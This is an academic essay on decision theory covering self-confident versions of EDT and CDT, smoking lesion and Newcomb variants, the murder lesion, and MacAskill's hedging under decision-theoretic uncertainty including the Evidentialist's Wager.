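They illustrate the resulting problem with an agent called Jane, whose credence in rain is exactly 1/2, but who thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so a standard theory tells her to take it. But she will lose $1, because her credence in rain is in fact 1/2, and the theory already uses that credence to evaluate bets on rain.

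Jane could also lose a bet on the rain itself, but she could have won it with the same credences. To win the bet on her credence, she would have had to be in a different decision situation. Isaacs and Levinstein propose Anti-Futility, the principle that a rational agent never chooses an act that must turn out worse than an alternative, given her actual decision situation. Standard EDT and CDT both violate it.

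Isaacs and Levinstein call a theory "self-confident" if it evaluates acts with the agent's credences conditional on her actual decision situation. If D is the variable for her decision situation and *d* is its actual value, these credences are P\*(s) = P(s | D = d). The formulas for EDT and CDT are otherwise unchanged:

- Self-confident EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P\*(s | a) × u(a, s)
- Self-confident CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P\*(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

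The agent doesn't have to know *d* or work out P\*. Her credences include a probability for each state given each decision situation she might be in, and the theory uses the probabilities for the situation she is actually in. If the states are independent of her decision situation, P\* is the same as P.

Both self-confident theories solve both versions of the smoking robots. A robot's utility function is part of its decision situation, so the theories condition on it. Given a smoke-lover's utility function, destruction is certain, so smoking is worth −90 and abstaining −100 with Demski's payoffs, and 10 and 0 with Treutlein's. Smoke-lovers therefore smoke in both versions, and non-smoke-lovers abstain. The module with the beliefs does not have to learn anything. The module with the utility function only has to query it for the probability of destruction given that utility function, instead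 of the overall probability.

Self-confident EDT still needs each act to have a probability above zero, now conditional on the decision situation. Exploration guarantees this for the robots. But if an agent is certain how she would choose in every decision situation, then only one act has a positive probability conditional on her actual situation, even if she has no idea which act it is. She then has the same problem as the Eve who was certain of two-boxing.

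### Jane's two bets

When nobody knows what Jane's credences are, she can also lose money on bets that look good to her. Suppose her credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she thinks each equally likely. If it is high, she gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the two possibilities with rain (one where her credence is high and one where it is low) and 0.2 to each of the two without. If it is low, she gives 0.2 to each possibility with rain and 0.3 to each without.

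A bookmaker offers Jane two bets, each costing 25 cents and paying $1 if it wins:

- Bet 1 wins if it rains and her credence is low.
- Bet 2 wins if it stays dry and her credence is high.

If her credence is high, she gives bet 1 a 30% chance of winning and bet 2 a 20% chance, so she buys only bet 1. She loses, because bet 1 can win only if her credence is low. If her credence is low, she buys only bet 2 and also loses, because bet 2 can win only if her credence is high.

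A self-confident theory reverses her choices. Conditional on a high credence, bet 1 has no chance of winning and bet 2 has a 40% chance (0.2/0.5), so she buys bet 2. Conditional on a low credence, she buys bet 1 for the same reason. The results are:

| | Standard theory | Self-confident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, high credence | −25 cents | −25 cents |
| Rain, low credence | −25 cents | +75 cents |
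| Dry, high credence | −25 cents | +75 cents |
| Dry, low credence | −25 cents | −25 cents |

The bookmaker makes the same offer in every case, so he doesn't need to know anything about Jane's state of mind that she doesn't know. Her credences also obey the usual laws of probability. She is exploitable because she doesn't trust herself. When her credence is low, she thinks the chance of rain would be only 40% even supposing that her credence is 60%. One could object that a rational agent should trust herself more than this. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that her credences may be as hidden from her as a stranger's, in which case she could reasonably distrust them.

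By her own standards, Jane should be glad to have a self-confident rule, because whether her credence is high or low, she expects to make 25 cents by following it and only 5 cents by following the standard theory. This is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. The theorem is usually taken to show that free information never has negative expected value, but it also applies to credences that the agent uses without learning anything.

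Good's theorem assumes that the agent's acts are independent of the states, which is false in Newcomb-like problems. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that an agent following EDT or CDT might sometimes expect to do worse with P\* than with P. They think this would count against EDT or CDT, because credences conditional on a truth are more accurate in expectation and so can't be worse guides to action. This argument is weaker than the theorem, because someone who already accepts EDT's reasons for avoiding certain information doesn't obviously have to agree that more accurate credences always lead to better choices.

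One objection to the set-up is that an agent can't be both self-confident and unsure of her own decision situation. If credences are nothing more than the odds at which an agent would bet, as Spohn and Levi assume, then an agent who will bet at any odds on her decision situation is certain of it. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this assumes only standard theories can be used to infer credences from behaviour, and they prove a theorem that allows their own version of EDT to be used instead. They add that an agent's bets don't define which acts are available to her, so she can have three options while believing that she has two.

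### The Psychopath Button

Self-confident theories can also change CDT's answer to another of Egan's counterexamples. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, but he thinks he probably isn't one, so CDT recommends pressing. Many people find this absurd, since pressing would be strong evidence that he was about to kill himself.

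Isaacs and Levinstein add that Paul isn't sure of his own utilities. He prefers killing all psychopaths to letting them live, provided he isn't one, but he thinks he may have the opposite preference. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −50 and leaving the button alone is worth 0. He thinks there is a 10% chance that he has these utilities. He also thinks that 80% of people who have them are psychopaths and that nobody without them is. His probability of being a psychopath is therefore 8%.

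- Under standard CDT, pressing is worth 0.08 × (−50) + 0.92 × 10 = 5.2.
- Under self-confident CDT, it is worth 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 10 = −38.

Under self-confident CDT, Paul should not press, and he can work this out without knowing his utilities. If he prefers killing psychopaths, he is probably one himself and would die if he pressed. If he prefers letting them live, he has no reason to press. Standard CDT is harder for him to follow because its recommendation depends on his utilities.

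Paul could have reached the same answer by deliberating. If he had noticed that he was inclined to press, he would have learned something about his utilities and become more worried that he was a psychopath. Self-confident CDT takes the utilities into account from the start, so its answer does not depend on how long he reflects.

But this works only if Paul's utilities indicate that he is a psychopath. Suppose instead that psychopaths and other people have the same utilities and credences, and psychopaths are just more likely to press. Then conditioning on his decision situation gives Paul no new evidence, and self-confident CDT recommends pressing, as standard CDT does. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the case's missing details could be filled in differently.

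### A choice of cigarette

The example for EDT is a version of the smoking lesion. Susan would rather smoke any cigarette than none, and somebody offers her a Camel. She doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, but smoking the Camel would be some evidence that she prefers Camels. She also believes that one of these preferences is correlated with a condition that causes cancer, but she isn't sure which preference she associates with it. In fact, she prefers Camels and associates that preference with the condition.

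Suppose Susan puts the risk of cancer at 20% for people who prefer Camels and 10% for people who prefer Marlboros, and that her probability of preferring Camels is 60% if she smokes and 40% if she refuses. Her risk of cancer is then 16% given smoking and 14% given refusing. With the payoffs from the smoking lesion, standard EDT values smoking at $841,000 and refusing at $860,000, so it recommends refusing. Susan can't easily tell that this is what EDT recommends. If her credences had linked cancer with Marlboros instead, smoking the Camel would have been good news.

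Self-confident EDT conditions on Susan's preference for Camels. Her risk of cancer is then 20% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth $801,000 and not smoking is worth $800,000. If she had preferred Marlboros, the risk would have been 10% either way, and smoking would still have been worth $1,000 more. Susan therefore doesn't need to know which brand she prefers to see that she should smoke.

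This gives defenders of EDT a new answer to Lewis's complaint about partly rational agents. Eells had to assume that Susan knows her own desires almost perfectly. Self-confident EDT makes her two risks of cancer equal however poor her introspection is, because it uses her actual desires rather than her impressions of them.

Under self-confident EDT, smoking could still be evidence of cancer if the condition also influenced Susan's choice in some way that did not involve her credences, utilities or available acts. In Newcomb's problem, self-confident EDT would recommend taking both boxes if the predictor relied only on the player's decision situation, even if the player knew very little about herself. It might still recommend taking one box if the predictor also relied on something else, such as a habit the player had not noticed. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore expect the dispute to continue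 between the self-confident versions of EDT and CDT.

### Whether such a rule can guide an agent

Many philosophers think that a decision theory should guide the agent who is deciding. Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. The fact that an act would have the best results can't guide her in this sense, because she may have no idea which act that is. A self-confident theory seems to have the same defect. It tells an agent to bet her life against a nickel that her decision situation is what it in fact is. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that she would probably expect to die and have no idea why she had accepted the bet.

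They reply that no theory meets Jackson's standard once agents can be unsure of their decision situations. Suppose an agent is highly confident that it will rain, but has little idea how confident she is. Under a standard theory, she should bet on rain at even odds because of a credence that she can't identify. Agents can also be wrong about which acts are available to them. If John reaches for a $100 bill on the pavement and his back gives out, picking up the bill was never available to him, though he had every reason to think it was. They argue that an agent who is unsure of her decision situation is already something of a sleepwalker, so she might as well be one "who takes winning bets."

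The two bets are less alike than this suggests. The agent who is confident of rain can think about the weather, conclude that it will probably rain and bet accordingly. She doesn't need an opinion about her own credence. The agent who stakes her life for a nickel can't reason her way to the bet like this, because everything she believes counts against it. If she tried to follow the self-confident rule by estimating her decision situation, she would again be relying on her uncertain credences. An agent can reach the answer by showing that it is the same for every possibility, but only in special cases such as Paul's and Susan's.

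The rule is more persuasive as advice to someone building an agent. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a builder who can't make a robot called Hal certain of his own credences and utilities but can choose how Hal's acts depend on them. The builder would do well to make Hal self-confident, whether or not Hal could explain his bets. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that, by the same reasoning, if the builder could make Hal's acts depend directly on his height, Hal should also act as if he were certain of his height. They single out the decision situation because every standard decision theory already uses it, but not the agent's height, to select an act.

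## Knowing which decision theory one follows

Suppose an agent is vague about its beliefs and desires but sure that it follows EDT. This looks like a modest piece of self-knowledge, yet it may be enough to make the smoking lesion contradict itself. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski calls the case ill-posed for this reason. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Eve knows that she follows EDT, and the statistics on smoking describe agents like her.
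2. These agents all know about the lesion, and they care about smoking and cancer to the same degree.
3. EDT therefore gives all of them the same advice, which on the usual reading is to refrain.
4. They take the advice, with or without the lesion.
5. So the lesion makes no difference to who smokes, although the description says that it does.

Sjölander's model gives the same result. If the lesion affects neither an agent's decision theory nor its model of the world, the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. The correlation would also be absent if everyone followed CDT, because everyone would smoke. This matters less for CDT because its recommendation never depended on the correlation.

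Schwarz reports a related argument from Ahmed, though he is not sure he understands it. Suppose Eve knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. She then learns from refraining only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the lesion, so refraining is not better news after all.

Demski's argument depends mainly on the premise that the statistics describe agents like Eve. The usual description of the problem does not specify whom the researchers studied or how those people decided whether to smoke. This is a reference-class problem, because Eve belongs to many groups, and the link between smoking and the lesion may be strong in one and absent in another.

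### Whose habits the statistics describe

The easiest way to make the case consistent is to suppose that the people in the study followed no theory and had never heard of the lesion. A commenter on the online post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* thinks that Eve could then ignore their choices and smoke. On this view, other people's choices are evidence about hers only if they had similar information and decided in a similar way. She still has a choice, and EDT advises smoking because nothing connects her act with the lesion.

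The answer is the same in a mixed population. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 people follow no decision theory and 1,000 follow EDT, and that half of each group has the lesion. Among the people who follow no theory, 90% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. The EDT followers all decide not to smoke, but 2% of those with the lesion and 2% of those without it smoke by accident.

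| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4,050 of 4,500 (90%) | 450 of 4,500 (10%) |
| EDT followers | 10 of 20 (50%) | 490 of 980 (50%) |
| Everyone | 4,060 of 4,520 (90%) | 940 of 5,480 (17%) |

If Eve treats herself as a random member of the population, smoking is worth about $111,000 to her and refraining about $822,000, so she refrains. If she uses the figures for EDT followers, her risk of cancer is 50% either way. Smoking is then worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, so she smokes.

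Eve should use the figures for EDT followers, because she knows she is one and EDT requires her to use everything she knows. EDT still recommends smoking if all its followers reason this way. All but the 2% who slip would then smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers among EDT followers would still have the lesion. In the whole population, 83% of smokers would have it, compared with 10% of non-smokers, so the published correlation would remain.

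This makes the description consistent, but it is no longer a counterexample to EDT. Someone who wants to keep the counterexample could answer that "EDT followers" is too broad a group. The correlation has to disappear almost completely within that group. If 12 of the 20 accidental smokers had the lesion instead of 10, Eve would refrain again. Another commenter on the same post wonders whether to compare oneself with all one-boxers or only with those who one-boxed grudgingly because of EDT. Knowing which theory people follow doesn't tell us how well they apply it, and a lesion might affect that too.

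### A lesion that changes desires

The lesion could instead change what people want without affecting how they reason. Everyone can then follow EDT, and know that they do, without all making the same choice. In a case from Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Everybody else has at most a weak desire to smoke. Under EDT, carriers should smoke. People without the gene should refrain, provided that they don't know which desire they have, because refraining is then excellent evidence that they don't have the gene.

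Here the correlation exists among EDT followers, each of whom has a choice in the ordinary sense, since she acts on her own preferences. EDT also gives people without the gene the advice that critics object to. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the scenario is coherent, but he thinks it looks all right.

Demski's smoking robots repair the case in the same way. The drawback of this repair is that the agents must not know that they have a very strong desire, or at least not know how strong it is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* cites this requirement as one reason to prefer predictor blackmail as an objection to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also let the lesion determine whether the agent likes smoking. In their graph for Fiona, who follows FDT, her act can depend on either of two procedures, and the lesion determines which one, so it never has to change what either procedure recommends.

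### A lesion that changes the decision rule

Neal describes a lesion that affects which decision theory people use. In his story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. They all wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer, and some smoked while others refrained. Researchers later found that such a correlation had come to exist, but when they interviewed smokers and non-smokers, they found no difference in their beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is that the lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

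Ahmed and Eells had rejected this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who knew nothing about it. EDT and CDT agree for those people, so he reasoned that the lesion must cause smoking in some way other than by affecting the decision rule. Neal replies that one can suppose everyone knows about the lesion. Eells argued that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal answers that this would require everyone to have identified the right theory, whereas the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that people can think carefully about decision theory for decades and still be wrong.

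The reply to Eells is convincing, but Neal then says that Eve has no informative "tickle" before she decides, so EDT seems to advise her to refrain. Whether EDT does so depends on whether she knows which theory she follows. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it follow CDT, while 90% of people without it follow EDT. Once Eve knows that she follows EDT, her chance of having the lesion is 10% whether or not she smokes. Like a tickle, this knowledge means that her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her risk of cancer is 10.8% either way, so EDT advises her to smoke, which is worth $893,000, compared with $892,000 for refraining.

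If every EDT follower knew this much, they would all smoke, and the correlation would disappear from later studies. So the correlation in Neal's story can last only if most people don't know which rule they use, or don't take it into account. Neal allows that people may use their rules unconsciously. Eve still has a choice in his story, because the lesion works through her reasoning.

### The murder lesion

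A lesion might also override reasoning. Levinstein and Soares discuss this possibility using James Joyce's murder lesion problem. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot called Alfred. A fifth of the population has a lesion that strengthens people's resolve but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he takes revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0.

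From these figures, two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. EDT therefore values shooting at (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, and recommends holding fire. CDT begins with the 20% chance of a lesion and values shooting at 2. As in Egan's case of Mary, expecting to shoot makes shooting look worse, and CDT is indifferent when the agent's probability of having the lesion reaches 25%. (Levinstein and Soares say that she then shoots with a probability of 25%, but this is right only for a perfect correlation. With the stated figures, it is about 32%.)

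They find that the description is incomplete for FDT. FDT is a fixed function, so the same probabilities, graph and utilities always give the same output, and no lesion can change that. If the lesion affects who shoots, something other than FDT's output must sometimes determine the act, and the description does not specify what. A follower of CDT may not notice the gap, because she thinks of herself as intervening directly on the act.

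Levinstein and Soares fill the gap in one of many possible ways. They suppose that everybody has one of two built-in programs, and that people with the lesion are more likely to have the one that favours shooting. With probability *y*, the program automatically shoots or abstains, depending on its type. Otherwise it does what FDT recommends. FDT's output matters only in those remaining cases, where the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds (1 − *y*) × 2 to the agent's expected payoff, so FDT recommends it.

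That recommendation doesn't fit the statistics if they describe people wired in this way. If FDT recommends shooting, the shooting rates with and without the lesion add up to 2 − *y*, which is at least 100%. The description gives rates of 80% and 10%, which add up to 90%. The model can produce those rates if FDT recommends abstaining and *y* is 0.9, but Levinstein and Soares consider abstaining the wrong answer. So the inconsistency returns unless the statistics come from other people, or the chance of being overridden differs between people with and without the lesion. In the second case, being in control would be evidence about the lesion, and their argument for using the 20% figure would need changing.

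Under EDT, what an agent should do depends on what counts as the agent's act. Schwarz reports Ahmed's view that if a lesion comes between intending to smoke and smoking, the agent's real choice is whether to try to smoke. Trying is no evidence about the lesion even if smoking is, so under EDT the agent should try, and Schwarz agrees. Likewise, if Eve assumes that her reasoning is in control when she evaluates shooting, the chance of a lesion in the symmetrical model is 20% and she should shoot. She has a choice only when her reasoning, rather than the lesion, controls the act.

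### Judging agents from outside

The online post *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* proposes keeping the original statistics and changing who applies EDT. On the embedded reading, the agent in the problem follows the theory and knows that it does. It uses the theory to evaluate acts, and can also infer from the fact that it follows the theory what it and others like it will do. On the external reading, an evaluator outside the problem applies the theory to agents who need not follow it. The post argues that the agents in the smoking lesion can't all follow EDT, but that an evaluator who follows EDT can still assess people who don't.

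The external reading also helps when an agent's decision theory is known and permits only one act. The post's example is an updateless agent that is certain to one-box, so it is odd to ask what it would have earned by two-boxing. An evaluator can still compare both acts without assuming that the agent follows any particular theory.

This preserves the description but somewhat weakens the objection to EDT that the smoking lesion was meant to support. An evaluator using EDT would rank ordinary people who refrain above those who smoke, because those who refrain are less likely to get cancer. But critics of EDT say that it gives its followers bad advice. If the evaluator explained the ranking to some of these ordinary people and they began choosing by EDT, they would no longer belong to the group that the statistics describe.

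### Why Newcomb's problem is different

A predictor can be accurate about the followers of every theory. If EDT followers take one box and CDT followers take two, the predictor can fill the opaque box for 99% of EDT followers and leave it empty for 99% of CDT followers. Eve can know which group she belongs to without contradicting the predictor's record. If EDT recommended taking two boxes instead, the predictor could foresee that too. In the mixed population above, by contrast, half the EDT followers have the lesion whether or not EDT recommends smoking.

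This doesn't settle what EDT recommends. If Eve thinks the predictor looked only at her theory, she may learn nothing further about box B from her act, in which case she should take both boxes. A good predictor would then leave box B empty. The description is consistent whether EDT recommends taking one box or both.

Sjölander distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by drawing an arrow from the agent's theory to the prediction. He asks which theory a policymaker should impose on everyone. With the usual payoffs, and assuming that EDT followers one-box, EDT makes people richer than CDT if replacing EDT with CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only facts that the new policy doesn't change, such as age and education, the predictions stay the same and CDT followers get $1,000 more than EDT followers would.

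So a predictor who relies on such facts can bring back the reference-class problem. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a predictor who checks only for a gene that most two-boxers have, and fills box B for people without it. One commenter would one-box only if the predictor tends to be right whatever decision theory people use. If the earlier players had chosen on impulse and the predictor had just judged their impulses, the commenter would take both boxes.

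In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone and puts the million in the box if most people one-box. Suppose Eve knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and thinks these equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her chance of finding the million is 80% if she one-boxes and 20% if she two-boxes, so EDT recommends taking one box. If she knows that she follows EDT and that hardly anybody else does, her choice is almost no evidence of what the majority does. Her chance is then about 50% either way, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

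### A perfect lesion and a perfect predictor

In the comments on an online post called *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant argues that if the correlation between smoking and the lesion is perfect, the problem is the same as Newcomb's with a perfect predictor. Suppose that everyone who ever smoked had the lesion and everyone who refrained did not, including people who knew about it. The participant thinks that anyone who would one-box should then refrain from smoking. *Did EDT get it right all along?* also defends one-boxing in medical versions of Newcomb's problem, using a new case with the same structure as the smoking lesion.

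Others in the discussion object that a perfect lesion would make smoking irresistible, leaving nothing to decide. The participant answers that a perfect predictor would make one-boxing irresistible in the same sense, and that physical laws may determine all our acts anyway. This is a good answer, since an act can be fully determined and still depend on the agent's deliberation. The participant then imagines a predictor who first decides whether to put the million in the box, then adds a device to the box that influences the player's brain so that the choice matches. The device works through the player's thoughts, so choosing feels normal. A critic replies that the information that determines the act is now in the device.

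Given the same conditional probabilities, EDT gives the same verdict in each of the perfect cases. But it is hard to see how Eve could have those probabilities while knowing that she follows EDT. EDT gave the same advice to all its earlier followers who knew about the lesion and shared Eve's desires. If some smoked and others refrained, something stopped some of them from following that advice. If they all refrained, none of them had the lesion, and Eve already has strong evidence that she doesn't have it either.

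In that second case, it matters why EDT followers never have the lesion. If a biological link between following EDT and lacking the lesion would remain even if they all smoked, smoking wouldn't give them the lesion, and the perfect correlation would no longer hold. If somebody foresees who will smoke and gives the lesion to exactly those people, the correlation would hold even if EDT's advice changed, but that person is a predictor. The claimed equivalence therefore holds only when the lesion depends on what the agent's reasoning will conclude, as the contents of box B do.

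*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents a version of the smoking lesion problem that doesn't use statistics about other people. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. The paper argues that the tickle defence can't save EDT here, because the correlation is perfect. The announcement is about this agent, so it doesn't matter which group the agent belongs to. If an EDT follower has no lesion, refraining from smoking makes the announcement true.

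But an honest predictor can make this announcement only to people for whom it is true. If EDT followers always refrain when they hear it, those of them with the lesion will never hear it. Their policy of refraining changes who hears the announcement, but not how many people have the lesion.

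## Being unsure which decision theory is correct

An agent can be unsure which decision theory is correct and still be sure which one she will act on. An agent who is convinced by EDT might also worry that she will take the extra $1,000 anyway.

In a reflective agent, doubt about which decision theory is correct tends to produce doubt about which one she will follow. Suppose Sophie wants to act on the correct theory but is still working out which it is. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she will end up favouring EDT and one-box, and that otherwise she will two-box, so her probability of one-boxing is 30%. Even if she knows her beliefs and desires perfectly and never acts by mistake, neither act has a probability of zero, so EDT gives a value to both. The 30% is a prediction about her own thinking, not her credence in EDT. If she had finished thinking, gave EDT a 30% chance of being correct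 and always acted on the likelier theory, she would be certain to two-box.

### Weighing the theories

Acting on the likelier theory ignores how much is at stake under each. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty*, proposes that an agent should instead weight each theory's values by her credence in that theory, an idea that Nozick had briefly considered in the 1990s. If *c* is her credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, the value of an act *a* is:

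M(a) = c × (EDT's value for a) + (1 − c) × (CDT's value for a)

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If an agent has credence *c* in EDT and 1 − *c* in CDT, and weights these amounts by her credences, she should take one box when *c* × $979,000 is greater than (1 − *c*) × $1,000. This holds when *c* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%, so an agent who is 99.8% sure that CDT is correct should still take one box.

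This treats every dollar as equally valuable. In his thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill says he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1,000,000. That makes the stakes for him about 99 times higher under EDT than under CDT, and the threshold about 1%.

The verdict reverses as the sum in the transparent box grows. If that box holds $T, EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000 − T and CDT favours two-boxing by T, so one-boxing wins if *c* is above T/980,000:

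| Transparent box | Credence in EDT above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $98,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | 50% |
| $882,000 | 90% |
| $980,000 | 100%, so it never wins |

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use the first and last of these cases to argue that an agent should take her doubt into account. When the transparent box is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT strongly favours one-boxing, so Sophie has nothing to lose by taking one box. When it holds $980,000, EDT is indifferent and she has nothing to lose by taking both. But if she ought simply to follow the correct theory, then whichever theory is correct, her choice doesn't matter in one of the two cases. They also imagine a $5 book that proves which theory is correct. EDT and CDT both count buying it as a waste of $5, since each already recommends an option, yet buying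 it seems sensible when lives depend on the choice.

Weighing the theories can even lead Sophie to an act that she is sure the correct theory does not recommend. MacAskill credits Toby Ord with an example in which she plays two games at once against an infallible predictor. In the first, the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box may hold another wish and a stick of gum. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in each game, although in the second this gains only the gum. CDT recommends taking both boxes in each game. If Sophie has a reasonable credence in both theories, she should take only the opaque box in the first game and both boxes in the second.

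Nozick preferred to treat the weights as the legitimate force of each principle, so the weighted verdict is itself the correct one. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained, whereas credences are weights the agent already has.

### Intuitions that follow the stakes

Many people would one-box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking lesion and leave the psychopath button alone. Neither EDT nor standard CDT gives all three answers, but MacAskill thinks that people may be hedging between them. He estimates the stakes in each case by asking what risk an agent would accept if her act caused the bad outcome. He imagines that a smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance of moving into the high-risk group for cancer, so she would refrain only if her credence in EDT were above about 10%. He himself would not accept even a 1% risk of death to rid the world of psychopaths, so the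 threshold for leaving the button alone is below 1%. A person whose credence in EDT is between 1% and 10% would therefore give all three of the usual answers.

His intuitions also change with the stakes. If the lesion made people burst into flames on their 35th birthday, and Susan had only a whim to smoke the day before hers, he thinks she clearly shouldn't. When the stakes are equal, with $10 in the transparent box and $20 or nothing in the opaque one, he feels almost no pull towards one-boxing. The pull begins when the opaque box may hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. With a perfect predictor, a person with a 5% credence in EDT would switch to one-boxing at that ratio. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

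The explanation works less well with the dollar values that decision theorists usually give the smoking lesion. With the figures used earlier for an agent who knows only the statistics, EDT favours refraining by $783,000 and CDT favours smoking by $1,000. The threshold credence in EDT is 0.13%, almost the same as in Newcomb's problem. Few people's credence in EDT would fall between the two thresholds, so people who one-box and smoke at these stakes must have some other reason.

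Readers may be unsure which decision theory is correct because they don't quite believe the descriptions of the problems. *Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2019), presents two professors who both seem irrational. Causey, who follows CDT, keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets. Each outlet predicts whether a person will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them, and the shock is slightly stronger if they don't touch it. If it predicts that they won't, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant melody if they do touch it. Evidentia, who follows EDT, prepares to shock a visitor because a device would have shocked the visitor twenty times last week if it had predicted that she would hold back. Elga regards these as the same problem with different details. He suspects that readers imagine an ordinary outlet and an ordinary smoke detector instead of the predicting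 devices, whatever the professors tell them.

Hedging could also explain why both professors seem irrational. Suppose the melody and the extra pain are each worth a fiftieth of a shock. Causey is then wrong to touch the outlet if one's credence in EDT is above about 2%, and Evidentia is wrong to shock her visitor if it is below 5%. Somebody with a 3% credence would condemn both, but somebody with a credence above 5% would have to side with Evidentia. MacAskill doubts that disbelief in the setup explains his own intuitions. He would still one-box if the stick of gum were replaced by ten thousand lives, and disbelief could explain that only if he thought there was at least a 1% chance that his choice affects the opaque box.

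Hedging also reduces the self-knowledge needed for the tickle defence. An agent certain of EDT can smoke only if the gap between the probabilities of cancer given smoking and given refraining is below 0.001. For a hedger with credence *c* in EDT, the limit is 0.001/*c*. Sophie's credence is 10%, so her limit is 0.01. Introspection that removes 99% of the original gap is therefore enough for her, although it was not enough for Eve.

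### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who has some credence in EDT should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT far more likely. They start with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one. If the altruist has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, weighting the stakes by her credences gives 0.088 lives in favour of one-boxing and 0.99 in favour of two-boxing, so in this case she should take both boxes.

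The first premise of the argument is that the agent should give EDT some credence, because experts disagree. The second is that the universe probably contains many agents who resemble her and face similar choices. Her one-boxing is evidence that they one-box too, and she cares about the people they save. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, since she has no causal influence on those agents. The last premise is that she should hedge between the two theories.

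The stakes under EDT must grow by a factor of 11.25 before one-boxing becomes the better choice for Sophie. Eleven perfect copies of her would be enough. If her one-boxing raised the probability that each other agent one-boxes by only one percentage point, each would add 0.088 expected lives, and she would need slightly more than 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, given one estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10,000 trillion future lives.

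Self-knowledge could weaken these correlations too. If Sophie already knows how she reasons, and so how similar agents reason, her act tells her little more about what they do. But with so many agents, even a tiny remaining correlation matters. If a billion of them face such choices, her act need only change each one's probability of one-boxing by about one in a hundred million. It is hard to believe that anyone knows herself well enough to rule that out. A bigger problem is knowing which agents resemble her in the relevant way, since few may be weighing decision theories at all.

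Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what Sophie does. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she should expect more agents to resemble her than to oppose her, unless she has a reason to think she is special. They add that an exact balance between the two kinds would be a striking coincidence, and that if most of these agents opposed her, EDT itself would recommend two-boxing. The point about coincidence is weaker than it looks, because EDT uses Sophie's expectations. If she had no idea which kind was more common, her expectations could balance even if the actual numbers did not. The argument therefore depends on the claim that similar agents are more common.

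### Comparing values across theories

The weighted sum makes sense only if a unit of value under EDT equals a unit under CDT. Philosophers who apply the same method to moral theories have no agreed way to equate units, since it is unclear how a broken promise on one theory compares with a lost life on another. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. A saved life is worth the same to Sophie whichever theory is correct, because EDT and CDT can use the same values for outcomes and differ only in the probabilities by which they multiply those values.

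One could instead rescale the values so that the gap between the best and worst act is always the same under each theory. With two acts, Sophie would then always follow the theory she thought more likely, even if only a stick of gum was at stake under that theory and a million lives were at stake under the other, so the shared scale seems better.

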